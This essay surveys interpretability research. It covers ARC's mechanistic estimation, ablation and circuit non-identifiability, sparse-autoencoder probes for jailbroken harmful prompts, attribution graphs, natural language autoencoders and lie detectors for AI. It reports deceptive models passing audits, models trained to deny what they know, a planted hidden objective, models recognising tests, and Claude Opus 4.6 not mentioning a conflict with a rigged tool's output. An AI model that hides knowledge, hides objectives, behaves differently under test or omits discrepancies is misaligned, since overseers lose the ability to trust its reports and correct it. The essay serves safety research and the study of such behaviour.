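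Suppose an audit catches 90% of deceptive models and never flags a safe one. If half of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive, 500 safe models and 50 deceptive ones will pass, so about 9% of those that pass are deceptive. If 95% of the candidates are deceptive, 50 safe models and 95 deceptive ones will pass, so about two thirds of those that pass are deceptive. The audit has the same error rates in both cases, but passing it gives much less assurance in the second, where training nearly always produces a deceptive model. ARC wants to prepare for the second case.

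Selection of this kind is still far weaker than training. Choosing one model out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of selection, while gradient descent can adjust every weight at every step. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision* similarly argued that choosing methods by their score on a signal should lead to obfuscation more slowly than training against the signal. This is a good defence of a laboratory that audits a few dozen versions, but it would be less convincing if AI systems automatically searched through a very large number of training methods.

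Christiano also worries that developers who find a problem may not have a good way to fix it. If they can't train against the tool that found it, they have to either guess which change to the training process will help or slow down. He would therefore value an explanation more if it were strong enough to train against, because developers could use it to correct the model directly.

Training models against ARC's own estimator would test the estimator severely, because gradient descent could exploit any error that made a dangerous model look safe. The train-and-explain conjecture doesn't directly rule out such exploitation, because it takes the training algorithm as given. If developers train against the estimate, the training algorithm depends on the explaining algorithm, so ARC would need to show that a suitable pair of algorithms exists.

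## Whether formal explanations can be found for trained networks

ARC's approach to models that hide their aims depends on explanations that ARC can't yet produce for any network of practical size. Christiano's two assumptions are, in effect, that a short enough explanation exists, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding it takes little more computation than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

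An explanation can exist but be too hard to find. If someone multiplies two 300-digit primes and publishes the result, the primes explain where the number came from, but nobody knows how to recover them from the number alone in a realistic time on an ordinary computer. The person who multiplied them could easily have written them down. Similarly, ARC hopes to find explanations of a network by watching its training instead of working only from the finished network.

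### The no-coincidence principle

The bet that formal explanations exist goes back to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's *no-coincidence principle*, which proposes that an outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it. ARC applies the principle to computations such as reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input, so the circuit shuffles the possible strings of bits. Random circuits of this kind seem to behave like random shuffles, even when they are fairly small. With 10 bits there are 1,024 strings, and the number of ways to shuffle them has more than 2,600 digits. A circuit that left every string unchanged would therefore be very unlikely to do so by chance. One possible reason is that its second half undoes its first half.

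Nobody can test a principle about "reasons" without defining a reason, so ARC has stated a precise version. Take a reversible circuit on 3n bits, and suppose that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random shuffle would give each of them a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. One would therefore expect about 2ⁿ cases, or roughly a thousand when n is 10, so a circuit with none is an outrageous coincidence. ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checking algorithm V, which receives the circuit and some advice, such that:

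- for every circuit with this property, some advice of manageable length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The 99% condition stops V from accepting every circuit. But V may accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice can be a good reason to believe a circuit has the property without proving it. The conjecture doesn't include a method for finding the advice.

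It would also be extremely hard to refute. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, V could check the property directly and ignore the advice. Refuting it would therefore require proving that P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. So for now, most of the evidence has to come from trying to explain things.

ARC's researchers looked at many famous mathematical theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find an informal explanation not much more complicated than the statement itself. This is some evidence that the behaviour of trained networks can be explained too, but mathematical statements may become famous partly because people can see why they should be true, and network behaviour isn't selected in that way.

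### Rare outputs of small language models

In an early test on trained language models, another kind of method outperformed the kind ARC prefers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers would choose a particular token next. They used eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words, and up to 256 target tokens for each. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have produced no instances of the target token.

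Two of the methods searched for inputs that trigger the token. They used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the token more likely and then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One version adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, which let it find combinations of input tokens that jointly trigger the token.

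The structural method, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), doesn't need to find a triggering input. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the output.
2. Split each recorded activation into two parts, a and b, chosen so that the parts are uncorrelated.
3. Presume that a and b are independent, so that any a could have occurred with any b. This turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones.
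4. Report the fraction of the artificial activations that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. If the token appears only when a and b are both unusual, QLD can estimate how often that happens even if no single run had both. In the ideal case, where both parts matter equally, QLD would need only about 32,000 runs to detect a one-in-a-billion event.

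Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average losses over the eight kinds of input:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to ordinary sampling here) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
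| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD beat the constant guess but lost to both search methods at every size. Its advantage over the constant guess also shrank, from about 32% with one layer to 18% with four. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, it improved for a while and then levelled off at a loss still worse than the search methods'. They concluded that a and b weren't independent.

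QLD isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that its recorded activations are typical. So the experiment shows that a crude presumption of independence works poorly on real transformers, but we can infer little from it about what a mechanistic estimator with good advice could do.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in structural methods because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that applies SHA-256, a standard way of scrambling data into 256 bits, to its input and outputs the resulting hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a model against an importance-sampling estimate would essentially be adversarial training, which developers can already do without ARC's help.

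A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and estimates the probability as zero. QLD makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other because language models' activations have extreme outliers. This mostly made QLD overestimate the probability of rare events. The follow-up proposes breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplying their conditional probabilities. For instance, nine steps with a conditional probability of one in ten each give a total probability of one in a billion.

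### Random halfspaces, formulas and permanents

In 2025 ARC turned to problems with random parameters, which have no learned structure to explain and so need no advice. These problems test whether deduction can match sampling in that setting. Solving them can't show that trained networks have explanations anyone could find, but ARC needs deduction to work here because every network has random weights when training starts. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post by ARC, compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of training.

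ARC began with random *halfspaces*. The problem is to estimate what fraction of all directions in n-dimensional space lie within 90 degrees of every one of k random directions. The default guess is 1 in 2ᵏ, but some of the k directions will happen to point roughly the same way, which changes the answer. This is equivalent to estimating how often all k neurons in a single random layer are active at once.

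ARC's algorithm considers the k conditions one at a time. After each one, it approximates the function "all the conditions so far hold" by a polynomial and drops the high-degree terms. It keeps terms up to the largest degree d for which nᵈ is no more than the number of samples it is compared against. With n = 100 dimensions and a million samples, it would keep terms up to degree 3.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to new problems, including estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula made of three-variable clauses and estimating the permanent of a matrix of random 0s and 1s. In each problem, the main difficulty is deciding which parts of the running result to discard. The algorithm keeps the parts most likely to matter once the remaining factors are multiplied in, which it can identify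 because the distribution of those factors is known.

The algorithms roughly match or beat sampling for halfspaces and formulas, up to logarithmic factors, but they are further behind for 0–1 permanents. ARC previously listed permanents of matrices with random entries of +1 and −1 among its solved problems, but now calls that case trivial because the terms are already uncorrelated.

The solutions also rely on symmetry. ARC has only a partial solution for random directions drawn from a distribution that favours some parts of space over others. It doesn't yet know what happens when a learning algorithm chooses the directions, or whether that case would need advice.

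### Random multilayer networks

ARC's strongest result so far is about *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gives a method for estimating each output's average over normally distributed inputs when the weights are random. The method, cumulant propagation, carries statistics of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

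For any fixed number of layers, cumulant propagation provably reaches a squared error of about ε² on wide enough networks in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons in each layer. Sampling is slower by a factor of n, taking time proportional to n²/ε². The proof requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². It also requires the neurons to apply polynomial functions, which excludes the ReLU, although ARC believes it could extend the result. The theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width, so the networks may need to be very wide.

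So ARC also measured the performance of ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. It compared its estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples, on five random networks of each depth:

| Hidden layers | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

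These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, because ARC made no serious attempt to speed them up on hardware. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

The method's main weakness is depth. ARC conjectures that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Its measurements roughly agree with this. If K is 3, doubling the depth multiplies the bound by 8, and doubling the width as well cancels the increase. The error from sampling doesn't grow with depth. ARC believes that some mechanistic algorithm shares this advantage, but it hasn't found one.

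ARC's algorithm needs two adjustments to compete with sampling. When ARC removed them, the error stopped falling as the network got wider. The more important idea behind them is that the covariance between two different neurons shrinks with width, but a neuron's own variance doesn't, so an approximation that is good enough for the covariances leaves an error in the variances that doesn't shrink. The algorithm therefore calculates each neuron's variance separately. ARC says it discovered these details only because its goal was to beat sampling, which is a point in favour of using the matching sampling principle to guide research, whether or not the principle is true.

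The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. ARC replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 only when its input exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. With the computing power for 5,695 samples, sampling gives little information about probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. ARC's algorithm had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, around two in a million. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. Its advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer, as ARC had hoped. But the event was just a neuron exceeding a threshold in an untrained network.

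ARC also trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network's weights stopped being random as soon as training began.

### What the contest measured

The White-Box Estimation Challenge gave other people a chance to do better at estimating the average activation of every hidden neuron in a random ReLU network (AIcrowd, *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*). Prizes totaled more than $150,000 over two phases, including $50,000 for the first, according to a contestant's account (jamesrahenry, *Predicting a network without running*). The first phase closed in August after a final public rescore (jamesrahenry, 2026, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*).

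One entry shows how a contestant could beat ordinary sampling without explaining anything. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) runs the same fixed set of test inputs through every network, using a faster way to multiply matrices. The inputs are spaced so evenly that they give exact averages for simple enough polynomials. By its author's account, the entry scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. Its squared error was only about 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the improvement apparently came from using less than the full compute budget. Since the method uses the weights only to run the network, ARC would probably not call it mechanistic.

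It isn't surprising that sampling did well in the first phase, since the networks had 32 layers and ARC's algorithm already did worse than sampling at 8 layers of the same width. The wider, shallower networks of the second phase have one layer for every 64 neurons of width, the same ratio as the four-layer networks on which ARC's algorithm beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. If ARC's formula for the error is right, cumulant propagation should do well in this phase. That would confirm a known result on larger networks, but wouldn't solve the algorithm's problem with depth.

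### Proofs about a trained transformer

Other researchers have tried to turn explanations of trained networks into proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, trained to output the largest of K numbers. They wanted to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy using as little computation as possible.

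The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with K. When K is four and each number can take 64 values, there are already nearly 17 million inputs. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of the model. It might show, for example, that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, and then bound how much everything else could interfere. Proofs that check less directly have to allow for more possible error, so they usually guarantee a lower accuracy.

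Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding of the model. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes proofs shorter, and that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. Interpretability researchers can use such proofs to grade an explanation without relying on whether it sounds convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they favor explanations that are accurate and simple, and because they can be applied to mechanistic explanations that researchers found in other ways.

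The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call *compounding structureless errors*. After an explanation has described the pattern in a set of weights, some patternless noise remains. If 100 unrelated errors of size 0.01 affect the model's score for the right answer, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model is almost certainly correct, but the proof can't confirm it. The problem gets worse when errors from one part of the model pass through another.

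This is much the same difficulty that led ARC to give up on proof, and Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic ones like ARC's. Their work therefore gives some independent support to ARC's view that proof is the wrong standard for networks. It also gives reason to doubt that proofs will scale to larger models. Even though the models were tiny and had a simple task, the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, and the researchers couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention layer copies.

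### From random weights to learned ones

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are nearly normally distributed, and the largest corrections to that approximation are the simplest. Training can make particular complicated relationships among neurons much more important. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that the advice would specify which of these relationships to track.

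ARC made its first serious attempt at this with a network that has one very wide hidden layer and in which only the output weights are trained. Cumulant propagation is unsuitable even for this network, because some choices of output weights make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs and puts the coefficients into the advice. It believes an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside gradient descent. But calculating the network's average output from the coefficients requires summing an infinite series, which ARC could do by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on the series, and Winer's 2026 overview suggests that the problem is still unsolved.

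ARC's current best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all of AlphaZero's weights, so in one sense a very short program explains everything about it. But running that program would mean repeating all of the training, so the advice might also include a longer program that runs faster, an even longer one that runs faster still, and so on.

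ARC knows of a problem with the simplest version of this idea. A network could begin by running its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The structure that matters might then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights would miss it.

Architecture is another gap. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing the same weights at every step makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. M₁₆,₁₀ is both recurrent and trained, so it combines two problems that ARC hasn't solved even separately. ARC has suggested extending its results to random transformers, the architecture behind language models. A four-layer MLP from its paper has about 330,000 weights, while commercial models have many billions.

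### Which facts need an explanation

David Matolcsi, who asked where the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would draw the line between facts that need an explanation and brute facts, worked there from October 2023 to January 2025. He set out his doubts in a sequence of posts that ARC shared on its website. He thinks a formal language for all heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC's attempts hadn't got very far. His biggest worry is about models that learn from real data.

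GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The reason lies in American political history, which isn't inside the network, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept the prediction as what Matolcsi calls an *empirical regularity*. The danger is that an explanation might accept a model's good behaviour in the same way and leave out any deception behind it.

ARC hoped to design a loss function that scores explanations, and to let an algorithm with a limited budget work out what is worth explaining, instead of drawing a fixed line between facts that need explaining and brute facts. A defender of this plan pointed out that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent produces a model that memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" but works out from a general idea of gravity that apples and pears both fall. Nobody specifies which facts to handle in which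 way; the division emerges because it reduces the loss. The defender argued that a model that deceives people does so for reasons, so a good enough loss function for explanations wouldn't treat the deception as a brute fact.

Matolcsi replied that he could see why training learns a good model of the world, but that this doesn't get rid of scheming. The search for an explanation would have to reliably explain scheming even where it doesn't affect the network's performance, while ignoring everything else that doesn't affect performance. He couldn't see how any loss function would do that.

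This seems to be the most serious objection to the bet on compute. ARC could answer that it wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe, so scheming matters however little it affects the training loss. But a search can't correct its explanation without evidence that the explanation is wrong, and samples don't provide that evidence when catastrophes are too rare to appear in them. ARC would have to prove in advance that its algorithm for finding explanations leads to accurate estimates, which it hasn't yet done for trained networks.

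Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, replied to Matolcsi that, in his personal opinion, the best case for the programme didn't depend on the whole plan. He thought that heuristic arguments developed well enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would very likely be useful for something, much as complete reverse-engineering would be. He agreed that the goal was daunting and said ARC's top priority should be to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

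Matolcsi objected that even this smaller goal couldn't avoid empirical regularities. After discussing the objection with others, Hilton decided that Matolcsi was basically right, because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real data. They had thought of only one possible exception, in which developers define the inputs and the catastrophe formally, for instance by using one neural network to generate the inputs and another to recognise catastrophes. But a network that generates realistic inputs would also have learned from real data, so ARC would face the same question when it tried to explain that network.

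Hilton still expected empirical regularities to be no harder than the rest of the problem, and easier to study once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but he now thought ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Winer said that real data had once been a problem ARC didn't know how to approach, but was now a series of bounded technical questions it hadn't got around to.

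## Whether partial accounts stay true outside the conditions tested

The laboratories' methods already work on large trained networks, but researchers test each account of a model on a limited set of inputs and then rely on it more widely. An account that passes every test can still be wrong about untested inputs.

### What a good score shows

Each of the usual tests gives an average over a particular set of inputs:

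| Test | Quantity measured | Inputs it averages over | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well the probe separates examples that have a property from those that don't | Labelled examples kept out of training | Whether the probe reads the property, or something that accompanied it in the labelled data |
| Patching | Change in the output when an activation comes from another input | Pairs of inputs that researchers chose | Whether the swap works on other pairs, and whether other components could have the same effect |
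| Ablation | Change in the output or loss after researchers remove a component, or everything outside a circuit | Examples of one task | What the removed parts do on other inputs |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Error in the rebuilt activations, or loss recovered | A sample of text | Whether the model uses the features, and what the error contains |

*Loss recovered* compares three runs of a model. Suppose a language model's loss is normally 3, rises to 10 when researchers set one layer's activations to zero, and is 3.35 when they replace those activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered 6.65 of the 7 points, or 95%. The missing 5% could come from slightly worse predictions on all text or from complete failure on a few rare kinds of text.

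A circuit can pass an ablation test on one distribution and fail on another. For example, a toy network takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − 10). A researcher draws both numbers at random between 0 and 10, claims that the first neuron is the whole circuit, and tests this by replacing the second neuron with its average over those inputs. The second neuron is always 0 because y never exceeds 10, so the replacement never changes the output and the circuit gets a perfect score. On inputs where y exceeds 10, the same replacement changes the output and the circuit fails.

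Now let y range from 0 to 20. The second neuron is active half the time, and the supposed circuit's answer is too low by up to 10. More samples from the first distribution would never have revealed this error, but anyone who read the second neuron's weights would have noticed the threshold at 10. Deducing an estimate from structure is appealing because it can catch such errors, though nobody can check every threshold in a large model by hand.

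### Twelve neurons and a constant

An ablation's result also depends on what researchers substitute for the original activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

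Yavuz ran similar experiments on much smaller models. In one, Yavuz picked the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most when a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. By these tests, the neurons look like part of a circuit for recalling capitals.

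But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons have nearly the same value on every question. The 27% effect came from setting them to zero, which removed a constant that the rest of the network relied on, and apparently no information about any particular city.

In another experiment, the neurons did seem to carry relevant information. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with the values they had on a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. Across three models, this shifted the preferred answer to the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 riddles. A few of the 12 neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neuron in common could each shift the answer. The groups also worked on rephrasings of the same riddle but had a much weaker effect on other riddles.

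### Backup components

Another weakness of ablation is that other parts of a network may compensate for a removed part, which is called *self-repair*. Yavuz recounts that Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small while studying indirect object identification. When they removed the attention heads that normally performed the task, other heads took over. McGrath and colleagues later described the *Hydra effect*, in which the layers after an ablated layer compensate for it.

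Suppose one head adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, and a backup head adds 4 only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 1, so it looks one-fifth as important as it is. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. Researchers would have to ablate both to see the full effect, and a model with 1,000 components has about 500,000 pairs to try.

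Whether a partial account holds outside the tested conditions matters to anyone who wants to remove a dangerous mechanism from a model. An ablation might stop the behaviour in every test but leave a backup mechanism that the tests never activated.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

If two subsets of neurons can each produce the same change, there may be no single correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) studied this problem, called *non-identifiability*, in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

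The researchers ran each circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether.

They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for each one inside the network. They counted a match only if changing the network's activations always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on a causal test didn't determine which algorithm the network used.

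Researchers often also require a circuit to be *complete* and *minimal*, two criteria that *Evaluating Explanations* lists alongside faithfulness. But Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the simplest.

It is unclear how this applies to large language models, which have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks. When the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. Yavuz found separate sufficient subsets more often when a model had low confidence in its answer. This might mean that there is less ambiguity for high-confidence answers, but the result was exploratory and came from a few riddles.

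One reply is that the differences may not matter. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that one could pragmatically ask only that an explanation help predict or control the network. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but give identical predictions.

The comparison with physics favours interpretability too much. The two formulations in physics agree about every experiment, whereas two circuits that pass the same tests have only been shown to agree on the tested inputs. Choosing either circuit would be harmless if both gave the same answer wherever developers used them, but someone who wants to know what a model will do in a new situation can't be sure that they will.

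Another reply is that circuits with different parts may carry out the same computation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, searching for the circuit with 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, such as how to ablate components and how to score the result. Fewer than half (7,561) produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size and most important layers, of the kind a company might file with a regulator.

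Two combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. When Mahale compared only the layers of same-sized circuits, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement barely better than chance.

These circuits contain some information, because random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, on 38% of pairs. Mahale's study covers one small model and one task, so the figures may not hold for larger models or better methods. But a circuit in a published paper usually comes from one choice of settings, and this evidence suggests that another reasonable choice could have located the behaviour at the other end of the network.

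### A prediction about sparse probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported on an attempt to detect users with harmful intentions. They had wrongly predicted that probes built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation. They expected the ordinary probe to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, while a probe restricted to a few features would have to rely on relevant concepts such as danger or violence.

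The model was Google's open Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

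Each probe's score is its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar data but noticeably worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of the prediction.

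The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A test on familiar data alone would have suggested that the SAE left out almost nothing relevant.

SAEs helped the team notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. The team then cleaned the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe too and so made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover such accidental patterns about as well (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

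Smith and colleagues said their own result wasn't enough to justify a change of direction. But several other groups had reported similar disappointments, and the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It still kept SAEs to explore data and puzzling behaviour.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

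The experiment also supported partial accounts, since a simple probe worked almost perfectly on new prompts and new jailbreaks. But the team didn't know why. The model might represent harmful intent as one concept, or the probe might combine many weaker clues. It is hard to predict where the probe would stop working without knowing which is true.

### Graphs of a single answer

Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, introduced in 2025, trace how a model produced a particular output. The researchers build a *replacement model*, in which features from a trained dictionary replace some of the original layers. The dictionary is imperfect, so for each prompt they add an *error term* wherever the replacement's result differs from the original's. With these corrections, the replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, and the researchers can calculate how strongly each feature influenced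 the other features and the output.

The error terms contain whatever the features do not capture. If much of the influence passes through them, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained. Researchers also have to calculate new error terms for each prompt, so the exact match on one prompt does not guarantee anything about the next.

Researchers can still use a graph to answer a question about a single incident. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this result influenced its reply more than the tool's output did. So the model seems to have relied on its own calculation, although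 this doesn't excuse its failure to mention the conflict.

### Explanations in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools like SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because people still have to interpret their output. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Yogesh criticised is meant to avoid this by putting activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the resulting reconstructions capture 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

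This reward does not require a description to be true. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that produced the activation. They then checked the descriptions in several ways.

The easiest claims to check are about the text the model was reading, and a substantial share of these were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more useful for other purposes. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several points in the text.

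The researchers also tested whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also ran a causal check. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change into a steering vector and applied it. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

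For safety, the most important claims are about beliefs a model doesn't express, such as the belief that it is being tested. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made a scenario more realistic. The descriptions also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model's recognition of tests.

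Steering is the most informative of these checks because it changes the model's internal state directly. The other two also change the text, and an NLA might infer from a scenario's content that it looks like a test, even if the model has not drawn that conclusion. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, so it may sometimes mistake text about tests for the model's belief that it is being tested.

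NLAs have been most convincing as a source of ideas that researchers could check by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to find training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. AI auditors equipped with an NLA also found the cause of a planted hidden objective without the access to training data that had made earlier audits easier.

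### Lie detectors in 2026

A probe that detects lying would be one of the most useful partial accounts, but researchers need known lies to train and test it. Most studies have instructed a model to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this evidence is ambiguous, because the model may be playing a deceptive character without intending to make anyone believe something false. Training a model to say false things has a similar problem, because the model may come to believe them.

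In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to create lies they could verify. They trained 13 models, each with 27 billion parameters, to hide something. One kind believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model's chain of thought showed that it knew the truth.

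They scored detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the median scores:

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
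| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model says whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Another language model, which read the chains of thought, did best on the trained lies, with 0.82. The comparison favours this model because the researchers selected conversations in which the chain of thought revealed the truth.

The cause of the drop differs between detectors. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions instead of training to make the model keep the same secret about gender, the first two detectors still did badly, so they seem to struggle with this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the model to lie made its lies harder for this probe to detect.

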